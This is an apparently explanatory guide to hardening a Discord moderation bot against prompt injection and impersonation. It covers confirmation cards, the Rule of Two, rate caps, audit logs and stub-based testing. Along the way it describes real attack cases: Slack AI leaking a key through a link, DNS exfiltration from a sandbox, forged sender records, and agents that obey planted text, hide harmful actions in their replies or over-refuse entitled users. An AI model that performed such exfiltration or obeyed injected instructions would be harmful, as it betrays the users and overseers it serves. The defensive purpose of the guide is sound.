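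By default, OpenClaw puts all private messages in one shared conversation, which breaks this rule as soon as a second person writes. Its guidance warns against combining a shared inbox with broad tool access, even when each person has a separate conversation. OpenClaw saves transcripts as files on disk, so an agent with a tool that can read those files could fetch Ben's messages while talking to Ana.

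Notes in long-term memory can also carry a secret from one conversation to another. The program should store each note with its source, and load the note for a reply only if everyone who can read the reply can also read the source. If a note combines several sources, those readers must be able to read all of them.

### Links that carry the secret out

The bot can leak a secret even when it retrieves only what the requester may read and shows the reply only to her. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this with Slack AI, the assistant built into Slack. A user kept a secret key in a private channel. The attacker, who couldn't open that channel, posted an instruction in a public one, which Slack AI would search even if the user hadn't joined it.

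When the user asked Slack AI for her key, it retrieved her private message and the attacker's instruction together. It followed the instruction and answered with a link inviting her to log in again. The link pointed to the attacker's server and contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker. Slack AI had read only messages the user was allowed to read, and only she saw the answer. Slack first described searching public channels as intended behaviour, and later said it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' data.

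Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside in one agent. Slack AI openly had the first two. The link provided the third, although nobody had given the assistant a tool for sending data out.

On Discord, a link may leak a secret without anyone clicking it. Discord loads many linked pages to build previews, and that request can send the whole address, including the secret, to the attacker's web server. If Ana's planted text got the bot to put a reporter's name into such a link, the name could leave the Discord server even though the bot posted it in the moderators' channel. Dev can have the program turn off previews and remove every link from the bot's answers except those to messages on his own Discord server.

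If the bot can open web pages, its requests can carry secrets in the same way. Dev could stop the model from adding a name to the end of an address by letting the bot open only addresses that appear in full in somebody's message. But Ana could still post 32 different addresses that lead to her own site and get the model to choose among them. From each page the bot opens, she would learn which of 32 values the model picked, which is enough for one letter of a name. It is safer to let the bot open web pages only in runs that have read nothing private.

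Secrets may still leak when web requests are blocked. AgentCore's tool for running code has a sandbox mode that is supposed to have no network access. *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that BeyondTrust sent data out of it through DNS, the system that turns website names into numeric addresses. The code puts the secret into the name it looks up, and the lookup carries it to a DNS server the attacker controls. After BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025, Amazon decided the behaviour was intended and told customers who need complete isolation to run the tool in a private network, where they can filter DNS lookups.

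## Confirmations and limits for bans and announcements

A ban or an announcement can usually wait a minute for a moderator to review it. If Dev lets a single run of the bot both read the public channels and call the ban tool, the program can hold each ban until a person confirms it. Moderators will confirm some bad actions by mistake, so he also needs to limit how many actions the bot can take per hour.

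### A typed "yes" and a button press

A typed "yes" goes to the model, which may apply it to the wrong request, as it could with Carla's earlier "yes, go ahead". The model may also write the confirmation question itself, and if it has read Ana's planted text, it may ask Carla about tidying up the thread and treat her answer as consent to ban Ben.

Even a model built to recognise consent can wrongly infer it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent's user has authorised an action. It allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated an earlier remark as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

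A sound confirmation doesn't need the model to interpret anything. If Ana's planted instruction makes the model call the ban tool during Carla's summary, it works like this:

1. The permission check allows the call, because Carla may ban Ben. The program stores the call instead of sending it to Discord, along with Carla's user ID, a random reference number and an expiry time ten minutes away.
2. Ordinary code writes a card from the stored values. It shows the action, Ben's user ID, name and rank, how many days of his messages the ban would delete, and the request that started the run. Under it are two buttons, "Ban" and "Cancel".
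3. Carla presses one. Discord sends the press to the program as an event, with her user ID and roles.
4. If she pressed "Ban", the program checks that the card hasn't expired and that nobody has answered it. It then runs the permission check again for the person who pressed.
5. The program marks the card as used and sends Discord the stored call.

Carla asked for a summary, so a card about a ban should surprise her. If the model had written the card, Ana could have used her text to get the button labelled "Show summary". The card should also show the ban's other settings, because a moderator who agrees to ban Ben hasn't necessarily agreed to delete a week of his messages.

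Teaching slides from UT Austin make the same point about software releases, where "approve deployment" is too vague. Their sample approval contains the approver's authenticated identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away, and a digest of the exact action, which is a short code computed from the action's data that changes if the data change. The program rejects any attempt to reuse the approval. Bernstein, a program that posts approval cards in chat, requires each decision to repeat the digest of the card the person saw. It also checks the expiry time against its own record, because old buttons can stay visible in a chat long after they expire.

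Having Carla confirm her own request catches planted instructions and the model's mistakes, but someone who has stolen her account can also confirm it. For bans on helpers, Dev could require a second moderator to approve the request.

### How OpenClaw binds an approval to a request

OpenClaw has an approval system for commands that an agent wants to run on a computer. Dev would have to build the equivalent for bans, but most of the design carries over. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the program stores a plan with the approval that contains the exact command, its arguments and the folder it will run in. If something changes the command after the request, the program discards the edit and runs the stored version. Earlier guidance said that the program rejected such edits, but the edited command doesn't run in either case. If the command runs a script and the script file changes after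 approval, the program refuses to run it, provided it could identify the file.

OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design note that describes both planned work and existing features, explains what happens when several people answer an approval request at once. The database records a request as allowed or denied only if it is still pending and its deadline hasn't passed, so the first answer stands. A separate mark prevents anyone from using a single-use approval twice. If the program restarts, it cancels any pending requests. Under the plan, a timeout always counts as a denial.

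Anyone who opens an approval link must still log in and have the right to decide. Similarly, according to OpenClaw, posting an approval prompt in a chat channel doesn't authorise everyone there to answer it. On Discord, only listed approvers can use the buttons, and approvals expire after 30 minutes by default.

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's approval process on Discord. OpenClaw checked the approver list when someone used the approval button, but not when someone typed /approve. Anyone allowed to send commands could therefore approve a command waiting to run on the host computer. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.3.24, and version 2026.3.28 fixed it. The model wasn't at fault, because ordinary code handles /approve.

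Some buttons offer no more protection than a typed "yes". An OpenClaw agent can create its own buttons, and OpenClaw's *Discord components and approvals* explains that clicks on them are sent to the agent as normal messages. The model chooses the label and interprets the click. An operator can restrict who may click the button, but nothing ties a click to a particular ban.

OpenClaw describes its approvals as "guardrails for operator intent", not as a barrier between hostile users. The approvals are also off by default.

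### The Rule of Two

Dev still has to decide which actions need a confirmation. In October 2025, Meta published a rule of thumb for this. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties an agent can have:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three dangerous properties in one session. If it needs all three without starting a new session, a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions. Meta took the idea partly from a policy for the Chromium browser and partly from Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a similar list.

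Dev's bot has all three. It reads what members write, it can open the moderation log, and it can ban people and post messages. He can remove any one of them:

| Properties left | What the bot would do | What Dev would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read chat and the log, and propose actions for a person to confirm | Moderation while no moderator is awake |
| A and C | Answer members, with no log, private channels or moderation tools | All moderation through the bot |
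| B and C | Moderate on moderators' orders without reading anything members wrote | Summaries of arguments, and log entries that quote members |

The design in the last row is harder to build than it looks, because a bot that never opens a public channel can still read Ana's text where the log quotes it. Meta's example in this category, an internal coding agent, filters its data by author.

The first row fits Dev's server best. Meta uses the same arrangement for a travel assistant, which must ask before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit.

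The rule's categories are loose. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a Meta diagram that labels any two properties "Safe" and all three "Danger". If Dev counted only private data under B, a bot that reads public chat and can ban people would have only A and C. It would be labeled "Safe", even though Ana could still use it to get Ben banned. Meta's description of the A and C combination excludes access to sensitive systems, so the power to ban probably belongs under B, but Dev has to infer this. Meta also states that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of an injection, such as false information in a reply.

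The other criticism, from the security company Evoke Security (2025), is that asking for human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta partly agrees, and gives a user who blindly confirms a warning as an example of how a design that follows the rule can fail.

### How often people catch a bad request

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, which security engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the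 same commands.

The figures come from a company explaining why it was replacing manual approval with its own classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't harm anything of theirs. Carla knows Ben and has to deal with the consequences, so she would probably do better, but that doesn't justify assuming she would do much better during a raid at three in the morning.

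Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of an agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove inattention. But when the agent asks people to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and include more detail about what will happen.

This is a reason for Dev to have the bot ask rarely. If it needs confirmation for kicks, bans and announcements, Carla may see a few cards a week, but if it also asks about every ten-minute timeout, she will soon press the button without reading. After a raid, one card listing twenty spam accounts is better than twenty cards, as long as the program puts anyone with a helper's role on a separate card where she can't overlook the name.

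Dev must also stop Ana from creating confirmation cards. In OpenClaw, people who can't approve a command can still request it, and the same arrangement would let Ben propose a ban for Carla to confirm. If members could make proposals too, Ana could send fifty to wear Carla down before sending the one she wants approved. The permission check should reject Ana's request before the program creates a card.

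An "always allow" button carries the same risk as SEAgent's permanent exceptions. For some tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to tools, OpenClaw saves this choice for one tool "with any arguments". If a ban tool worked that way, a moderator who chose "always allow" while banning a spammer would also approve later bans on anyone. OpenClaw is stricter with scheduled jobs, where a saved approval no longer applies if the command changes by even one byte.

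### Announcements

A wrongful ban affects one person until somebody lifts it, but a false announcement reaches people as soon as it appears, and deleting it doesn't remove the notification from their phones or undo a click on a scam link. Deletion may also be delayed because, according to Discord, removing another account's message requires the Manage Messages permission. If only Dev has it in the announcements channel, the post stays up until he sees it.

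In the eleventh case in *Agents of Chaos*, an impostor got Ash to email a false alarm to its whole mailing list. Shapira and colleagues report that within minutes, several study participants had contacted the researcher behind it about the urgent message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and failed only because of an unrelated suspension there.

A confirmation would have helped only if the program had sent it to the real owner's account by user ID. The impostor was giving the orders in chat and would have approved any confirmation request that appeared there.

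The card for an announcement should show the full text, the destination and roughly how many people will see it, so that even a tired moderator can easily tell a message to 3 people from one to 4,000. OpenClaw's approvals have an optional summary that can show the number of recipients and whether a post is public. The part of the program that requests the approval supplies these facts, and the chat software never infers them from the message.

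To restrict the tool further, Dev should fix the channel's ID in the program so that the model supplies only the text. In OpenClaw, by contrast, an agent with the message tool can send messages to other conversations and chat platforms unless the operator configures a restriction.

Mass mentions need their own control. On Discord, a message containing @everyone can notify every member who can see the channel, and @here notifies those who are online. An account needs the Mention Everyone permission to send these notifications. Dev's invitation link doesn't include that permission, but the bot also has whatever the server's @everyone role grants, so he should check that role too. The program can also send each message with a list of the mentions that may cause notifications. If the list is empty, @everyone appears as plain text and notifies nobody. The answer tool should use an empty list,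 since Ana could otherwise get the bot to alert the whole server with an ordinary reply.

A template for routine announcements prevents most of what an attacker would want the bot to post. Suppose the program writes the sentence and the model chooses only an event from a list of 20, a day within the next 30 and one of 48 half-hour starting times. The model can then produce 28,800 announcements. Some could send players to an event at the wrong time, but none contains a scam link. Any announcement that needs free text goes to Carla for confirmation. If it includes a link, the card should show the full address, and the program should accept only sites that Dev has listed, because the owner of an unlisted site could change the page after she approves the announcement.

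### Three removals an hour

A rate cap limits how often the bot may do something, whoever asks. In this example, which ignores confirmations for now, an attacker controls everything the model writes from 13:30 to 15:30. Carla keeps using the bot during that time, so the attacker's tool calls carry her rank and pass the permission check. Dev has capped kicks and bans at a combined three an hour.

| How the program counts | Most removals in the two hours |
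|---|---|
| No cap, one removal a second | 7,200 |
| Three per clock hour | 9 |
| Three in any 60 minutes | 6 |
| Three per moderator in any 60 minutes, with four moderators using the bot | 24 |

The clock-hour version allows nine removals because the attack touches three clock hours. The attacker removes three people before 14:00, three before 15:00 and three more after that. Counting back 60 minutes from each new request prevents this. The count should cover the whole bot, because planted text can act through any moderator who reads it. It should also survive a restart, and it should count people rather than calls, in case Dev adds a tool that bans a list of accounts in one call.

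Confirmations reduce the six bans further. If Carla catches each bad card with the testers' average probability of 13.6%, independently of the others, and switches the bot off when she catches one, all six get past her with probability 0.864⁶, or about 42%. On average, 3.7 people are banned. If she catches only 5% of bad cards, the rate for testers who had already seen many prompts, all six get through 74% of the time. These estimates are rough, but bad cards get through often enough that Dev needs the cap as well as the button.

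The program can also stop the bot after repeated failures. Anthropic halts its coding agent and calls in a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. On Dev's server, the program could turn off the moderation tools after three refused or cancelled removals, until Dev turns them back on in the settings.

A cap doesn't affect whom the attacker chooses. With Carla's rank, the six could include Ben and every other helper, which would help a raid more than removing six strangers. An attacker might also use up the cap on unimportant accounts so that the bot can't remove the raiders. The program should therefore tell Carla when the cap blocks a request, because she can still ban people from her own account.

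Caps work less well for announcements, because one scam link to the whole server may be all the attacker needs.

### Timeouts, logs and reversal

A cap of three removals an hour is useless when fifty spam accounts arrive in a minute. Dev can set a higher cap for timeouts, with a maximum length of one hour written into the code. An hour is usually long enough for a moderator to look at the account and decide on a ban, and a wrongful timeout ends even if nobody notices it. Six wrongful one-hour timeouts silence people for six hours in total, whereas six wrongful bans that nobody discovers for twelve hours shut people out for 72 hours in total, and those people then have to rejoin. Renewed timeouts must count towards the cap, or an attacker could extend them indefinitely.

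Dev has to know what happened before reversing anything. Discord's audit log lists the bot as the account that banned Ben, which doesn't help much when every moderator uses the same bot. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. Dev's program can include the user IDs of the requester and the person who confirmed in the reason it sends to Discord. Its own log should also record the ID of the message that started the run, the exact tool call and the lowest rank of any text in the context. OpenClaw's design keeps the record of who decided an approval for 30 days.

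The bot shouldn't be able to rewrite this log. If Dev keeps it in a Discord channel under the bot's name, the bot can delete its own messages there, so a file that the model's tools can't reach is safer.

When something goes wrong, Dev should first remove the bot's moderation permissions by hand. Otherwise it may ban people again after he lets them back in. He can then use the log to find each ban and lift it from his own account. Lifting a ban doesn't restore Ben's membership or his helper role. Ben needs a new invitation, and Dev needs to know which roles he had, so the program should save a member's role IDs before banning them. Messages deleted by a ban can't be recovered, so Dev could have the bot ban people without deleting their messages and leave deletion to moderators.

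When a false announcement is deleted, Dev should also post a correction in the same channel, because most people who saw the announcement won't go looking for one. If the announcement notified everyone, the correction should too.

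## Testing whether a message can gain authority

Dev could test his bot by logging in as an ordinary member and trying to talk it into banning Carla. If no ban follows, he won't know whether the permission check refused the call or the model never made one. If the model never made one, the check could still contain a mistake. He therefore needs one test of whether the program ever carries out a call that exceeds the requester's rights, and another of how often the model makes such a call.

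### Testing the code without the model

A stub is a small piece of code that stands in for part of a program during a test. Dev can replace the language model with a stub that emits any tool call an attacker could want, and replace Discord with a fake server that supplies events and records requests. He doesn't have to invent a persuasive message, because the stub emits the tool calls that a successful one would cause.

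The basic test covers five kinds of requester (the four ranks and none, as in a scheduled run), seven tools and three places (a public channel, the moderators' channel and a direct message). This gives 5 × 7 × 3 = 105 cases. Each timeout, kick or ban targets an ordinary member, and each search covers a public channel. Suppose Dev accepts no moderation or announcements by direct message and refuses every call without a requester. The program should then allow these requesters:

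| Tool | Public channel | Moderators' channel | Direct message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, search history | All four ranks | Moderator, administrator | All four ranks |
| Time out | Helper, moderator, administrator | Moderator, administrator | Nobody |
| Kick, ban, announce | Moderator, administrator | Moderator, administrator | Nobody |
| Read the moderation log | Nobody | Moderator, administrator | Moderator, administrator |

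That makes 41 allowed cases and 64 refusals. Dev has to test all of them, because a program that refused everything would pass the 64 refusal tests.

Some cases in the table shouldn't occur. For example, Ana and Ben could post in the moderators' channel only if its settings were wrong. The check would then let Ben time members out from there unless Dev's policy forbade it. This would do little harm, since Ben can time members out from other channels, but Dev might not have noticed this case without the table.

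The test should examine the requests that reach the fake server as well as the check's result. OpenClaw's flaw with typed approvals arose because two routes led to the same action and only one had the check. The fake server should receive no request to kick, ban or post an announcement until someone presses the confirmation button.

Dev can then add targets of higher rank. Three tools, four ranks of requester and three higher ranks of target give 36 more cases, of which the program should allow nine. He should also test pairs of calls, because two calls that are harmless alone can do damage together. For example, in the moderators' channel, Carla may read the log and may post an announcement, but the program should refuse an announcement from a run that has read the log. Seven tools give 49 ordered pairs, or 735 across all 15 combinations of requester and place. A computer can run these quickly,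 so Dev can repeat them after every code change.

Other tests change something about the people or the run:

| What changes | What the test does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | Renames Ana "Carla", then uses the digits of Carla's user ID as Ana's name | Ana's rights stay the same |
| ID in the tool call | Has the stub name Carla as the requester in Ana's run | Ana's rights stay the same |
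| Roles during a run | Removes Carla's moderator role before the ban call | Refusal |
| Role lookup | Makes the fake server return an error | Refusal of any call that needs a rank |
| Confirmation | Presses a used button, an expired one, and a valid one from Ana's account | No further ban |
| Sender records | Makes part of Ana's message look like a separate message from Carla | The program attributes all of it to Ana |

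The second test would have caught CVE-2026-27484 in OpenClaw's moderation tools. The last test is based on *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), which describes a forgery of this kind that worked against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it read Slack messages. The connector put senders' names, IDs and messages into one piece of text, so a message could imitate another sender's record. Dev's program relies on knowing who wrote each message to work out the lowest rank in a run.

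The stub test covers only the calls and situations that Dev includes, although he can also generate arguments at random. His fake server may differ from Discord, so he should repeat a few cases on a private Discord server with test accounts. When Carla's run picks up Ana's instruction to ban Ben, the program correctly produces a confirmation card, but the test can't show how often Carla will see such cards because that depends on the model.

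### Counting the model's attempts

For the second test, Dev puts the real model back but keeps the fake server. He counts every call that the requester had no right to make or didn't ask for, including calls the program refused.

*Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, counts successful attacks in two ways. The strict count includes only attacks in which the model completes the attacker's goal with the right arguments. The relaxed count also includes attempts with wrong or missing arguments. Dev should use the relaxed count, because a model that tries to ban the wrong account may ban the attacker's target on a later attempt.

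A low count of successful attacks doesn't always mean that the model resisted them. In the same paper, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions. But the model had often put off financial actions because details were missing, so the researchers told it that it had enough information to act. A moderation bot that keeps asking "which Ben?" could get a similarly misleading score.

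Dev has to repeat each attack because the model's output varies. Each trial should start with an empty context, so that an earlier refusal doesn't affect it. Suppose he runs 300 independent trials and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

If the true success rate were higher than 0.99%, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so 0.99% is called the 95% upper limit. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n* after *n* trials without a success. With one success in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

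A limit of 1% is high for a busy server, where members might make a thousand attempts in an evening. Dev needs about 3,000 trials without a success to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

The trials must also be independent. If Dev tries 30 messages ten times each, and each message nearly always gets the same response, he has effectively tested 30 attacks rather than 300, and the limit is close to 10%. The limit also applies only to attacks like those he tried, so a member who thinks of a new kind may succeed much more often.

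Dev should add adaptive trials, in which the attacker bases each attempt on the results of earlier ones. Defences that stopped nearly every fixed attack have mostly failed against adaptive ones. The rule of three doesn't apply to these trials because the attempts aren't independent, but Dev can record how many attempts the attacker needed to succeed, or how many failed before the attacker gave up.

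Dev should also send the same ordinary ban requests from Ana's and Carla's test accounts. A useful bot will attempt the ban for Carla but rarely for Ana. If it attempts bans equally often for both, rank isn't affecting the model's decisions. If it attempts them for neither, Carla will soon stop using it. Dev has to repeat these trials whenever he changes the model or its instructions.

### AgentDojo's Slack tasks

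AgentDojo is the widely used benchmark that comes closest to testing instructions planted in a chat workspace. Its Slack part pairs each of 21 user tasks with each of five attacker goals, for 105 cases. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one case in which the user asks the agent to read a web page, and the page contains an instruction to copy a channel's messages to an outside site.

The benchmark scores how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker's task succeeds (*SecOPD*, 2026). One run can count towards both of the last two scores, because the agent can complete both tasks.

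Results on the Slack tasks vary widely. In *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), one attack succeeded in 96% of the Slack cases against Qwen3-235B without added defences, and in 76% to 100% against other models. The agent's final reply often didn't mention the harmful action. In the multi-CaMeL tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added defences.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) reports that its defence allowed no successful attacks in any of its 12 main comparisons. The defence was also tested on *AutoDojo* (2026), which uses a model to work out why earlier injections failed and write better ones. Attacks on AutoDojo's Slack tasks succeeded about 1% of the time before the developers added further rules.

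AutoDojo also classifies the tasks by how much the user leaves open. In 18 of the 21 Slack tasks, the user leaves out a detail of the action, and in the other three, the user leaves out the action itself. Carla also leaves out a detail when she asks the bot to ban whoever posted a scam link, because she doesn't say who that person is. CaMeL's policy would block her request.

### Users of unequal rank

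AgentDojo places the attack in material that an agent reads for a legitimate user, so it doesn't test whether Ana can pass for Carla. Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer to testing that.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, introduced Muses-Bench and tested 26 models on it. In one part, simulated employees ask a model about confidential information that only some of them may see. Some of the others claim false authorisation, apply pressure or play a role. The privacy score measures how well the model keeps information from people who shouldn't have it, and the utility score measures how well it serves those who should:

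| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

The two GPT models kept secrets partly by refusing to share them with people who were entitled to them. Some models also did worse in longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, for example, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

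The results also depend on who else is present. When Yang and colleagues removed the other users, so that each model spoke to one person at a time, GPT-5.2's privacy score fell from 100.0 to 68.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 78.3 to 89.6. Dev therefore can't assume a model that behaves well in a public channel will also behave well in direct messages.

Muses-Bench scores written answers, not executed actions. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) used it in *Harness-MU* to test checks that run outside the model. Their program works out each user's permissions before the model runs, gives each user a separate context and searches every reply for forbidden text. They report that the program preserved privacy in all the access-control attacks, with four models. However, a search for particular strings can miss a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues also detected leaks this way in some of their experiments,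 so both the defence and the test could miss a paraphrased secret.

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the actions voice assistants executed when simulated people with different permissions shared one assistant. The assistant named the requester in every tool call, and the tools accepted that name without checking who had spoken. Depending on the assistant, 22% to 72% of sessions with tools included at least one call that named the wrong person or exceeded the speaker's rights. In a restaurant session, a guest with no access to any tool asked how many people a booking was for, and the assistant looked it up under another guest's identity.

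Many of these sessions still ended with the right result. When Lin and colleagues counted every session with an unauthorised call as a failure, GPT-Realtime-2's success rate fell from 65.4% to 52.5%. A test that checks only the outcome would miss many permission errors. Dev's program doesn't have to recognise voices, but his test with a forged ID checks for the same weakness.

### Direct requests in live group chats

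*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a working OpenClaw installation in WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups. An unverified group member mentioned the agent and asked for something harmful, such as turning off the firewall or sending cryptocurrency. The attacks had five goals on each of the three platforms, and all 15 combinations succeeded with each of five models. Attacks that put the same goals in emails succeeded only 2% to 20% of the time.

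Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw gave group messages the user role, whereas emails reached the model as tool results. This supports the suspicion that published success rates for planted instructions understate how often a member who addresses the bot directly would succeed. But the team ran each case only once. They also let anyone in the group trigger the agent and described this as the default, whereas according to OpenClaw's current documentation, group access is limited to an allowlist by default. The result shows what can happen when a stranger is able to trigger the agent, as every member on Dev's server is.

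Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for incoming text and a check on each tool call. With GPT-5.3-Codex, none of the benchmark's 169 attacks succeeded. If those were independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 1.8%. However, the team wrote the rules with these attacks in mind and doesn't claim that they protect against others. In ordinary work, the defence delayed or blocked nine of 899 tool calls.

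There seems to be no published benchmark in which people of unequal rank ask a bot to time out, kick or ban one another. Such a benchmark would test the hardest feature of moderation, which is that a harmful request can have the same wording as a proper one. In *Render Before Reading*, the attacker's goal is a tool call unrelated to the user's task. A defence could learn to detect the unrelated call, but this wouldn't help when Carla asks the bot to ban a scammer and Ana's text changes only the target.

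These benchmarks also don't test whether Dev's program accounts for Carla losing her role a minute ago, or whether it stops Ben from silencing someone ranked above him. Dev needs his own stub test to check both.

### OpenClaw's security audit

OpenClaw comes with a command that looks for risky settings. OpenClaw's *Security CLI* lists its checks, several of which concern shared servers:

| What the audit looks for | The danger on a shared server |
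|---|---|
| Allowlists that use changeable names | A member copies a trusted name |
| Private messages from several people in one conversation | One person's text affects another's request |
| Signs that several people use the agent | OpenClaw's normal design assumes one trusted operator |
| Open groups whose agent can use files or run commands | A stranger's message can reach those tools |
| Agents that can read each other's conversations | Text passes from a members' agent to a moderators' agent |
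| Emergency overrides left on | Name matching or another unsafe behaviour returns |

The ordinary audit reads only settings and files. A deeper version also contacts the running program and loads extra checks from plugins. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends running the audit after every settings change. It advises operators to address anything that combines open access and tools first, and the choice of model last.

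The audit can restrict open groups to an allowlist and tighten file permissions itself, but it doesn't turn off tools or replace passwords and tokens. If Dev ran his public bot on OpenClaw, the allowlist might stop it from answering members he wants to serve.

Dev would also keep getting the warning about shared use, because his server is shared. OpenClaw lets operators hide findings they have accepted, although it always shows a notice that some are hidden. He should hide only that finding, so that new problems still show up.

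None of the audit's listed checks sends a ban request from a member's account to see whether the program refuses it. An installation with the flaw in OpenClaw's moderation tools could presumably have passed the audit, because the flaw was in the code, not the settings. The audit also doesn't measure how often the model obeys a stranger.

The list also doesn't include a check of the roles on the Discord server. If Dev gives helpers the Ban Members permission by mistake, OpenClaw's settings don't change, and a permission check that reads Discord's roles will work correctly and still let Ben ban people. Dev has to compare the roles on Discord with the policy he intended.
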